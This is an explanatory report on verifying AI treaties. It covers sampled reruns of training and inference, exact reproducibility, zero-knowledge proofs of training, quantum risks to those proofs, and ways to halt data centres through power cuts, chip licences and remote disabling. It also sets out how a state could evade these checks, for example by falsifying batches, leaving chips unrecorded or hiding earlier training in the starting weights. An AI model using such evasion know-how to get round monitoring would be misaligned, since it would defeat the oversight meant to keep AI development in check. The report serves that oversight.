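Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar systems. One precedent Cankaya cites is CIVET, which uses simple hardware to analyse radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. An AI audit would need far more computing power, and its software would have to change whenever the rules changed.

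A check could run at a separate site that both sides have secured, or on the prover's own chips if confidential computing could prove what they were doing. One scheme by Harack and colleagues uses a separate site, in the form of a mutually verified data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that evidence from confidential computing depends on trust in the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their management of the encryption keys. A separate site avoids this problem and can be small because it handles only samples, so it looks more realistic for rival states in the near term.

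The parties would still have to decide where to put the sealed room. If every data centre had its own, the prover would not have to move its secrets out of the building, but each room would be another place from which they could leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its most valuable data there. Cankaya leans towards rooms inside the data centres but leaves the choice open. He considers leaks from a sealed room more serious than leaks past a tap, since a prover would tolerate almost no leakage of its secrets to the verifier.

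### How many samples are enough

The calculation is the same as for missing chips. If a share f of the recorded segments is false, the chance that k independent random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Chance of detection with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

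The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A site that answers a billion questions needs no more checks than one that answers a million.

At the site with 100,000 chips, the prover could reach MIRI's limit in 29 days using 1% of the computing. If it recorded that work under a false description, 300 checks during those 29 days would probably expose the deception. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take about 8% of the site's computing, and 36 checks spread over the year would have a 95% chance of finding a false record.

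Inspectors would have to sample jobs in proportion to the computing each one used. Suppose the records list a million small jobs and one false job that took 10% of the site's computing. Picking jobs at random would almost never select the false one, but picking chip-hours at random would select it one time in ten.

Checking inference records takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rerunning a sample of 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. This takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours at 40% of its peak speed. If 0.1% of the records were false, the day's sample would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

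However, this figure assumes independent checks, and Cankaya's example draws the 3,200 requests from only 50 batches (groups of requests that chips process together). If a prover falsified whole batches, inspectors would in effect have made 50 checks, and their chance of detecting this would fall to about 5%. They would do better to take each request from a different batch.

Training runs take more computing to sample. Suppose the site trains one model for 29 days and saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes, which divides the run into about 2,800 segments. Rerunning 300 of these would take 11% as much computing as the run itself. With a checkpoint every minute, there would be about 42,000 segments, and 300 reruns would take only 0.7%. A checking cluster of 1,000 chips could finish those reruns in about three weeks. But the prover would have to store about 210 petabytes of checkpoints, at 5 terabytes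 each.

Sampling is also much more likely to catch repeated cheating than a single false segment. If only one of the 42,000 segments were false, 300 checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Missing one segment matters little for a compute threshold, since one minute of computing adds almost nothing to the total. It could matter for a rule about training data, if the prover needed only a few minutes to train the model on forbidden material.

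### Computation that nobody recorded

The share f refers only to recorded computation. Suppose the prover keeps accurate records for 95,000 chips and none for the other 5,000. Inspectors could rerun every recorded segment and find no errors, while the 5,000 unrecorded chips reached 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

Rerunning has to follow the registers, searches, power meters and memory checks that test whether the records are complete. Shavit's protocol tests this with random snapshots, each of which the prover has to explain. The protocol would have to exempt some chips, however, because a chip's basic software cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the prover had agreed to have monitored.

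### Why repeated computations can differ

An honest prover could fail an audit if rerunning the same computation gave a different result. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that kept three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it first added the two small numbers to get 0.8, it would round the total of 100.8 to 101. An AI chip splits each large sum among many circuits, and the order in which it combines their results can vary with the type of chip, the software and the size of the batch.

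Inspectors could accept small differences, as Shavit did, but this gives a dishonest prover some freedom. The leak of a tenth of a bit per token in the earlier estimate for network taps comes from this tolerance. Cankaya therefore studied whether inference repeats bit for bit when every relevant condition stays the same.

He rented Nvidia chips from two cloud companies and ran models from five families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on two widely used inference programs. He did not alter the programs or switch on any settings that force repeatability. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. He compared the probabilities the models assigned to possible next tokens. They were identical whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. Two A100s rented from different companies also gave identical results.

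The exceptions were some models with weights compressed into whole numbers. Cankaya traced the problem to a small program that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, which changes from run to run. One model, Qwen 3 8B, gave different results between runs with this program but identical results with an alternative. Apart from such cases, the prover would only have to record a list of conditions. Only the batch size changes while a model is in service, and recording it adds one number for each step.

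The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote software that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a text of 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared in the most complicated part of a layer. This would let each government check the work on processors it trusts. However, the simulation is slow. Cankaya's estimates of the daily workload imply about 30 server processors for the 3,200 requests above, and nearly 3,000 for ten times as many requests of 100,000 tokens each.

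Exact repetition may also expose some unrecorded work. If a prover added a secret request to a batch recorded as having 64 requests, the rounding in the other answers might change, and a rerun of the recorded batch would then not match. But Cankaya found that some changes in batch size do not affect the results. When the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests made no difference. Some developers, including DeepSeek, use software designed to make answers independent of the batch size. This simplifies reruns but removes the evidence of hidden requests, so a treaty might have to require software that preserves it.

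These results come from one researcher and only from Nvidia chips. He has not yet extended the simulation to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. He did run several of them on real chips, and the results repeated exactly for all but one.

### Why training is harder to repeat

Cankaya did not test training, although most proposed treaties would mainly limit training. Training includes a backward pass, in which the system works out how to adjust each weight, and the chips then combine their adjustments. Programs for both steps can add numbers in the order in which they arrive. For example, FlashAttention-3, a program for one of the main calculations in a language model, does this in some cases on chips of the H100's generation, but it has a setting that fixes the order.

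Even if every program had such a setting, the prover would have to keep the whole system repeatable for as long as inspectors could ask about a run. In Cankaya's inference tests, a major update of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, so the prover would have to archive each version it used and keep it in working order. On a run with thousands of chips, it would also have to record how the work was redistributed whenever a machine failed. Shavit regarded repeatable training as a considerable technical challenge, and the prover would face it again with every new chip and training method.

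Making runs repeat exactly could also slow the chips down. Cankaya cites work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which making answers independent of the batch size reduced inference output by about 20%. DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own software for its V4 model. Developers have some reason to accept a slowdown even without a treaty, because a run that repeats exactly is easier to debug. DeepSeek's experience suggests that repeatable training is possible at a large scale, but this is a developer's description of its own system, and it does not show that an outsider could rerun a segment months later on other machines.

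A verifier could meanwhile use a statistical test that allows for rounding differences. One such test, DiFR, processes the question and the recorded answer together, which is faster than generating the answer again token by token. It can detect changes that affect the numbers at least as much as compressing the weights does, but it cannot rule out smaller ones. Amodo is using DiFR with network taps in its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, so the pilot does not depend on exact repetition.

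The pilot, in Sheffield, covers only inference. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, wants the UK's AI Security Institute to review the pilot and, if possible, test whether disguised training would go undetected. He has a commercial interest in the field's growth. His company estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on such tools in August 2026, and that total spending on the technology for international agreements had been less than £15 million.

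## Proving a training run with zero-knowledge proofs

Rerunning samples requires a guarded room in which computers process the prover's weights and data in readable form. Zero-knowledge proofs could make that room unnecessary. The prover would generate a proof on its own chips and send it to the verifier as a short file. The verifier could check the file on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights, the data or the code. Researchers have built proofs for single answers from large language models and for single steps of training. Nobody has proved a whole training run of a large language model, and the most detailed plan for doing so would prove only samples of the run.

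### What the proof would establish

For a treaty with a compute threshold, the prover would have to prove a statement such as "This training program produced this model from this data, using no more than 10²⁵ FLOP." The prover commits to the model, data and program by giving the verifier a hash of each, but keeps their contents secret. The verifier also knows the compute limit.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that a prover who follows the rules and whose statement is true can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a prover whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. In a treaty, these properties would respectively protect an honest state from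 false accusation, its rivals from being cheated, and its secrets from disclosure. The proof should also be succinct, so that checking it takes far less work than the computation itself.

A sound proof guarantees only what its statement includes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a design for proving the further training of an existing model, in which the statement includes the rules for choosing the training data and the order of the updates. The proof would therefore fail if the prover swapped in a forbidden example, skipped an update or changed a training setting. If the statement left out the rules for choosing data, the prover could train on any data and still produce a valid proof.

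### One training step as arithmetic

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. The training example has the input x = 2 and the correct output t = 10. The model predicts p = 6, so its error is e = 6 − 10 = −4. Multiplying the error by the input gives the gradient, g = −8, whose sign determines which way to move the weight. The training program subtracts a quarter of the gradient from the weight, so the new weight is w′ = 3 − (−2) = 5, and the model now predicts 10.

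The prover writes this step as four equations, which cryptographers call constraints:

- p − w·x = 0
- e − (p − t) = 0
- g − e·x = 0
- 4(w′ − w) + g = 0

The prover commits to all seven numbers before the verifier picks a random number r. The prover then multiplies the left-hand sides of the four constraints by 1, r, r² and r³, and has to show that the results add up to zero. If all four constraints hold, the total is zero for every r.

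Suppose the prover falsely claims a gradient of −9 and a new weight of 6. The third left-hand side becomes −1 and the fourth becomes 3, so the total is 3r³ − r². Like RSA, proof systems calculate with remainders. If they divide by the prime 101, this total leaves no remainder only when r is 0 or 34, so the false claim has 2 chances in 101 of passing. With a prime of about 2 billion, the chance is one in a billion, and further checks can reduce it. The prover must commit to its numbers before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose false numbers to fit r.

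A real training step has far too many constraints for the verifier to check one by one, and the numbers must stay secret. In one common method, the prover treats its list of numbers as points on a curve and commits to many more points on the same curve. Two different curves of this kind meet in only a few places, so changing one number changes almost all the other points. The verifier can detect the change by asking for a few random points. The prover mixes random numbers into the curve beforehand, so these few points reveal nothing about the original list.

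The two sides do not need to exchange messages. The prover can calculate r by hashing its own commitments. Any change to the numbers would change the hash, so the prover cannot know r before fixing them.

Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For many of these, the prover shows that the input and output appear in the same row of a public table. A 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, so the table can list them all.

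### Joining the steps together

The proof of the second step must start from the commitment to w′ = 5 that ended the first proof, so the prover cannot substitute a different model between steps. Each proof can also carry a running total of the computation. The toy step takes five operations, so the total is 5 after one step and 10 after two. Under a limit of 1,000 operations, the prover could prove 200 steps but not the 201st.

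Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can check its own proofs and prove that it did so correctly. It can repeat this until a single short proof shows that all the others are valid, then send that one instead of thousands.

The same approach works within a step. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a single pass through GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights, takes more than a billion constraints. Proving them together needs a great deal of memory, so Wang proves each layer separately and uses hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each proof is about 3.5 kilobytes.

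### What proofs have cost so far

Early proofs of training covered very small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a simple statistical model with about 1,000 weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen (2024) proved training steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. ZKAudit, from the same year, proved training for a smaller image network. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, also from 2024, proved inference, not training, for language models with up to 13 billion weights.

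The table gives the costs as Liang and colleagues report them, except for zkLLM, whose figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Training of a statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
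| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Inference | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A model's score on a test | 1.1 billion | 53 seconds | 17 MiB | 0.4 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware, and some need extra time to commit to the weights, so the table gives only a rough picture of progress. Checking times are already short enough for a treaty, but proving times remain a problem, particularly for training.

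Liang and colleagues avoid that difficulty by proving the model's test score instead of its training. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the committed model's score. This takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it cannot show how many FLOP went into the model. Because the trainer sees the test texts, the method does not suit questions about biological weapons that the verifier has to keep secret. The published proof times are sums of parts measured separately on artificial inputs, and the proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers.

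Inference proofs have improved fastest. *Sable* (2026) describes proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a single graphics card. Proving one text of about 4,000 tokens took 92 seconds, after about 24 minutes of setup for that machine. The system reproduces the model's arithmetic exactly, but its developers have not yet built the part that makes the proofs zero-knowledge. Proving is still slow on ordinary processors. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with only 0.27 billion weights, so a 6,000-token answer would take an hour and three-quarters. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Bing-Jyue Chen, who works on these proofs at the University of Illinois, said the gap between proving and inference had narrowed over two years. The workshop's organisers think it increasingly plausible that proofs will keep pace with the largest models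 in the coming years.

A prover willing to reveal a little information can use much faster methods. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate number in under 6 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample of them. But the sample includes some of the model's weights, so a rival state could collect more and more of the model by requesting many proofs.

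A proof of training must cover the backward pass and the update of every weight, as well as the forward pass. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, proves these steps for a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. It takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step on a model with 13 billion weights.

### A plan for the largest training runs

Shavit judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs of models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues later reported an estimate that proving would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) accept both judgments for existing systems but attribute the inefficiency to two constraints built into those systems, which they think a new design could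 remove.

Zero-knowledge proofs need exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round after each operation. Existing systems therefore convert a model's numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. The difference may not matter for inference, but verifying a treaty would require evidence of what the chips did. Proving every operation in a training step also takes too much computation to be practical for a run with millions of passes through hundreds of billions of weights.

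Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead have the prover commit to everything and prove a random sample. Before training, the prover publishes hashes of the starting weights, the data and a complete description of one training step. During training, its chips hash six sets of numbers in each layer at every step. The prover builds a tree from these hashes by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. With this last hash, it can later show that any single value was in the tree by supplying about 30 other hashes, even if the tree holds a billion values.

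A prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened, so network taps on the cables between machines independently record the numbers passing through. After the prover has committed to its hashes, the verifier picks a training step and some of its results. The prover repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the numbers into a proof program, which checks them against the hashes, the rules of the chip's arithmetic and the taps' record.

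For example, the verifier might ask about one number in the output of a layer. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, that number can be the sum of 16,384 products. The proof program recalculates this sum with the same rounding as the chip, using about 90 constraints for each product, or 1.5 million in all. If 1% of the layer's outputs were false, the probability that a sample of 4,605 outputs would miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

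Earlier systems use a shortcut to check a whole table of such sums. To check that A × B = C, they multiply both sides by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. The shortcut fails for rounded arithmetic because the two sides add the numbers in a different order, so even an honestly computed result may not match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their proofs would take 10 to 100 times less computation with a version that tolerated rounding, but nobody has yet found one.

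Under the plan, the prover starts by proving one full training step on data that the verifier picks at random from the committed set, which ties the published description to a real computation. During the run, the prover proves the sampled steps. Each of these proofs also includes the running total of FLOP, which must stay below the declared limit. The prover can merge all the proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes.

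### What the group measured and what it estimated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built this system. They mainly measured how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable, which checking a run by rerunning it would also require. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s and forced every operation to add its numbers in a fixed order. This slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192.

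They also tested how chips add their results together. Sums between two machines repeated exactly at every size they tried. Large sums among the chips inside one machine did not repeat exactly, and the settings that fixed this cut the transfer speed by 64% to 89%. Developers often split large models across the chips of a machine in a way that requires such sums at every layer. The group thinks a purpose-built program could avoid the slowdown but has not written one.

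The other important figures are estimates. The 90 constraints per product could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the group admits that its proving speed of a million constraints per second on each chip may be optimistic. From these estimates, it calculates that proving one full step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with sampling inside the step, would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. If a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, each step costs $1,000, so the proof costs 14 times as much as the step it checks. Rerunning the step would cost about $1,000 and check every operation, but it would need a machine that both sides trust with the weights.

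The group expects the extra work during training to raise the training cost by 2% to 10%, not counting the network taps. A mix of about 10,600 proofs would add another 0.33%, but most of these proofs cover a single operation and only ten cover a full step. The group's security calculation assumes a sample of 1,000 steps, and a sample of that size would miss a violation affecting 1% of steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget.

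Enforcing a compute threshold could take fewer proofs because violations would be easier to detect. A model larger than declared would not match the committed weights, and the taps would record any extra steps. If a prover trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. The group estimates that enforcing a threshold this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

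They hope to have a working demonstration within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights, and failure there would force them to redesign the whole system. Kaizen has proved a backward pass for ten times as many weights, but only after converting the numbers to exact arithmetic, so the problem is narrower than they suggest when they write at one point that nobody has proved a backward pass at that scale.

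The plan also does not yet cover much of how companies now build their best models, including mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and the traffic between chips inside a machine. The group regards all of these as additions to the basic design, but a treaty could hardly take effect without some of them, since most leading models already use mixtures of experts.

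### The overhead at the example site

The site with 100,000 chips needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose, purely for illustration, that proving a step took 1,000 times as much computing as performing it. Proving the whole run on the same site would then take about 79 years, while proving a random 0.1% of the steps would take 29 days.

Measured factors for inference are both above and below this one. Liang and colleagues' system takes 131 seconds to prove a pass of 512 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass needs about two FLOP per weight for each token, or 1.3 × 10¹³ in total. The A100 chip they used could do that in roughly 0.11 seconds at 40% of its peak speed, so proving takes about 1,200 times as long. The same arithmetic gives a factor of about 140 for *Sable*, whose proof is not zero-knowledge, when the comparison uses the example site's chips. The table applies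 these factors to the training run, although nobody has shown that they hold for training.

| Source of the factor | Factor | Proving the whole run | Proving 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimate with sampling inside each step | 14 | 13 months | 10 hours |
| *Sable*, inference without zero knowledge | 140 | 11 years | 4 days |
| Illustration | 1,000 | 79 years | 29 days |
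| Liang and colleagues, scoring a model | 1,200 | 95 years | 35 days |
| Estimate reported by Baker and colleagues | 500,000 | 40,000 years | 40 years |

If the prover divides the run into 42,000 one-minute segments, a 0.1% sample contains only 42. Checking those would have a 99% chance of catching a prover that falsified a tenth of the run, but only a 34% chance if it falsified 1%. Checking 300 segments would raise the 34% to 95%. Rerunning 300 segments takes 0.7% as much computing as the run. Proving them would take seven times as much computing as the run if each proof takes 1,000 times as much as rerunning the segment. If each proof takes only 14 times as much, the total would be 10% of the run's computing, which a government might accept to keep foreign equipment away from its weights.

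### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of one run covers only that run. If the site proved every step of a run on 99,000 of its 100,000 chips, the other 1,000 could still train a second model. As with rerunning, inspectors would need chip counts, power meters and memory checks to rule this out, and searches and factory records to find hidden capacity elsewhere.

A prover could also hide earlier training in the starting weights. If it secretly trained a model for three weeks and then committed to the result as its starting point, it could give a valid proof that covered only the final week. Shavit's rule about random starting weights would prevent this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have considered a check on where the starting weights come from, but it is not part of their basic design, and their analysis of how a prover might understate its computing does not cover this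 case. Until such a check exists, inspectors would have to rely on records of the site's earlier work and of any disks brought into the building.

A commitment fixes the training data but does not show that the prover has described them truthfully. A dataset labelled "school textbooks" could contain instructions for making pathogens, and the proof would still be valid. The same plan would let the prover run a public classifier on a random sample of the data inside the proof, and show that the share of forbidden material is below a limit. The reliability of the result depends on the classifier, which may miss coded or unfamiliar text. Inspectors could open some of the data in a guarded room and use the taps' hashes to confirm that the same data had entered the site. The proof was meant to replace such a room, but inspectors would need it for only a small part of the data. If another model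 wrote the data, inspectors would also have to find out where that model ran, because the proof would not cover its computation.

A valid proof also does not show that the model is safe, because a run that follows every rule can still produce a dangerous model. Liang and colleagues warn against reading even a proof of a test score as a broader guarantee of safety. No physical instrument can show that a model is safe either, so testers would have to examine the model itself, perhaps in a sealed facility. Memory checks could then help confirm that the site runs the model they tested.

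Hardware faults make it harder to interpret a failed proof. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one fault per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The 29-day run at the example site uses about 70 million chip-hours, so an honest prover could expect between 700 and 7,000 faults. Nobody has a reliable test for telling these faults from deliberate changes. Inspectors could compare suspicious results with the machines' maintenance records and rerun the affected steps.

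### Which mathematics the proofs depend on

Soundness holds only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, which vary between proof systems. Many rely on discrete logarithms. For example, 5 to the 6th power leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Calculating the 8 from the 6 is easy, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the remainder to the exponent. Elliptic-curve systems use a version of this problem with points on a curve, which allows shorter keys.

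Quantum computers threaten this whole family. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would let a sufficiently powerful quantum computer break widely used encryption. It would solve discrete logarithms and factor the large numbers behind RSA. No existing machine is powerful enough, but the institute points to designs from 2026 that bring such a machine closer.

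Liang and colleagues' system reuses code from zkLLM, and both use an elliptic curve. Anyone who could calculate discrete logarithms on the curve could change the weights after committing to them and prove false statements about them. The weights would probably stay secret, because their type of commitment hides its contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The danger in a treaty would therefore be forged evidence, particularly if a verifier asked new questions in 2035 about commitments made in 2027.

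The core of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design is a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hash functions. Shor's algorithm does not break these, and longer hashes can counter the best known quantum attacks. The design uses SHA-256 in the network taps but a newer function, Poseidon, for most hashes inside the proof, because checking it takes only about a hundredth as many constraints. Cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in Poseidon. If they found one, the prover could switch to another function that needs few constraints, but this would not repair commitments it had already made. Some systems wrap a STARK in a shorter proof based on elliptic curves, which would make the design vulnerable to Shor's algorithm.

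The taps and the verifier also sign their records. If they used RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the records even if the proof was sound. They would need signatures designed to resist quantum computers, several of which the US standards agency NIST has approved. One is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

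AI has begun to cast doubt on these assumptions. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattices with results that its unreleased models had found. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said that one result would speed up quantum attacks on the problems behind ML-DSA, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. It still considered ML-DSA one of the strongest algorithms available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice ML-DSA relies on.

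On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director. The agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but did not identify the cryptography. They judged that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, yet urged industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes these unpublished discoveries from Anthropic's papers and notes that outsiders have to guess which algorithms they affect.

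A treaty's designers therefore cannot use the statement to determine which proof systems are still safe. The secrecy is also a problem between rivals, because American companies and agencies know of weaknesses that a Chinese verifier may not, and China could keep similar discoveries secret. A cautious verifier might accept only proofs based on well-studied hash functions, even if they need more resources, or demand a second proof based on unrelated mathematics.

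## Stopping the chips

Reruns and proofs can expose a forbidden training run, but they do not stop it. Stopping it would require cutting the power, removing equipment, or using chips that shut down on command or when their permission expires. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own AI systems so they can halt dangerous ones. It adds that no single button can shut off an AI that runs on many machines. A treaty would also have to work when the machines' owner, and perhaps the owner's government, wants to keep them running.

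### Five ways to stop a data centre

The table compares five methods at a declared site with 100,000 chips. The times are rough estimates for a host state that does not resist.

| Method | Who has to be there | Time until the chips stop | How to reverse it | How other states can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The grid operator, and someone to shut off the backup generators | Minutes, or days if the generators keep running | Restore the power | Power meters, infrared satellite images |
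| Disconnect or remove equipment | Technicians and inspectors | Hours for cables, days for servers | Reinstall it over days or weeks | Seals, cameras, serial numbers |
| Send a stop order | Nobody, if the order can reach the chips | Seconds | Send a second signed order | Signed replies from the chips, lower power use |
| Let operating licences expire | Nobody | Up to one licence period | Issue new licences | Lower power use, the authority's records |
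| Destroy the chips | Technicians and inspectors | Days or weeks | Impossible | Inspectors watch and certify the destruction |

Cutting the power needs no new technology. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdles to controls at the level of the data centre, but say that controls built into chips lack even working prototypes. However, data centres have batteries and generators for when the grid fails. The example site can perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on each day that its generators run, so someone has to enter the building and switch them off. The host state controls both the building and the grid, so this method depends on that state's cooperation.

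Removing the equipment takes much longer. At eight chips per server, the site has 12,500 servers. If each crew removed four an hour, 50 crews would need about 62 hours. Unplugging the cables between servers would be quicker and would break up a large training run, though each server could still compute on its own. Inspectors could then seal the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and sealing every server at this site would take more than half that number.

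Destroying the chips prevents anyone from reversing the stop, but it is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the site's chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Their draft has inspectors certify any destruction and normally forbids owners to salvage parts. They considered destroying the world's AI chips and shutting down the factories, after which a state that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because monitored chips can still do useful work.

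Chips could also destroy themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists ways for a chip to respond to tampering, including blowing internal fuses and igniting a thin reactive layer on the silicon. A false alarm would permanently damage the chip. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per day, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about one every ten days, and each loss could interrupt legitimate work.

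### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot check

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, a state must power off chips if the treaty's technical body decides that its verification methods do not give enough assurance about how they are used, even if nobody has shown that the state cheated. Inspectors, or instruments that the body has approved, must then continually check that the chips stay off. The article also allows devices that would let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance.

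Inspectors can check that chips are off far more easily than they can check what running chips are computing. At a working site that draws 130 MW, a power meter could miss 10,000 chips, but a site that is off should draw almost nothing. Lights and security equipment would still need some electricity. If inspectors allowed 1 MW, about 770 chips could keep running and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. Inspectors would do better to disconnect and seal the circuits that supply the chips than to rely on the building's meter.

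If applied strictly, Article VII could shut down many data centres on the day it took effect, because most of the monitoring tools are still untested. Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring matures, chips will either need inspectors constantly on site or have to be switched off. They would allow sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, to use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, but admit that other states might consider this unfair.

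### How an operating licence works

Unlike most chips, a chip that needs an operating licence stops working unless someone keeps renewing the licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed this for AI chips in data centres. A protected security module on each chip would block it from operating unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The think tank was mainly concerned with export controls and saw international agreements as a later use.

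Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock functions built into its processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licences to pause AI development. An authority could renew them automatically in normal times and refuse when it wanted a pause. This would work even for chips with no internet connection, since someone could carry the licences in on a disk.

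One version of the licence cycle has five steps:

1. When the chip starts, its allowance is zero. It generates a large random number that it has never used before.
2. The owner sends this number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number together with an allowance of time or computation. The signed message is the licence.
4. The chip uses the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built in, to check the signature. It also checks that the licence contains the number it generated.
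5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds the allowance to its counter and counts down as it works. At zero it stops, or slows down, until it receives another licence.

The fresh number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose the authority uses the small RSA key from earlier, with the public pair 33 and 3 and the private key 7. The chip generates the number 4, and the authority's signature is 16. For the next licence, the chip generates 5. If the owner resubmits 16, the chip's check gives 4 instead of 5, so the licence fails. The correct signature is now 14. With a key of realistic size, only the holder of the private key can produce the correct signature.

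### A licence by software update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how to add licences to existing chips by changing their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Each licence lets one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its circuits. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off, whatever their work. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

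Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already has the main security features that licences need. It checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and can block a return to an older version. He estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, but he presented only a design. Unless new hardware prevents it, an attacker could still alter the chip physically, though doing so reliably to thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

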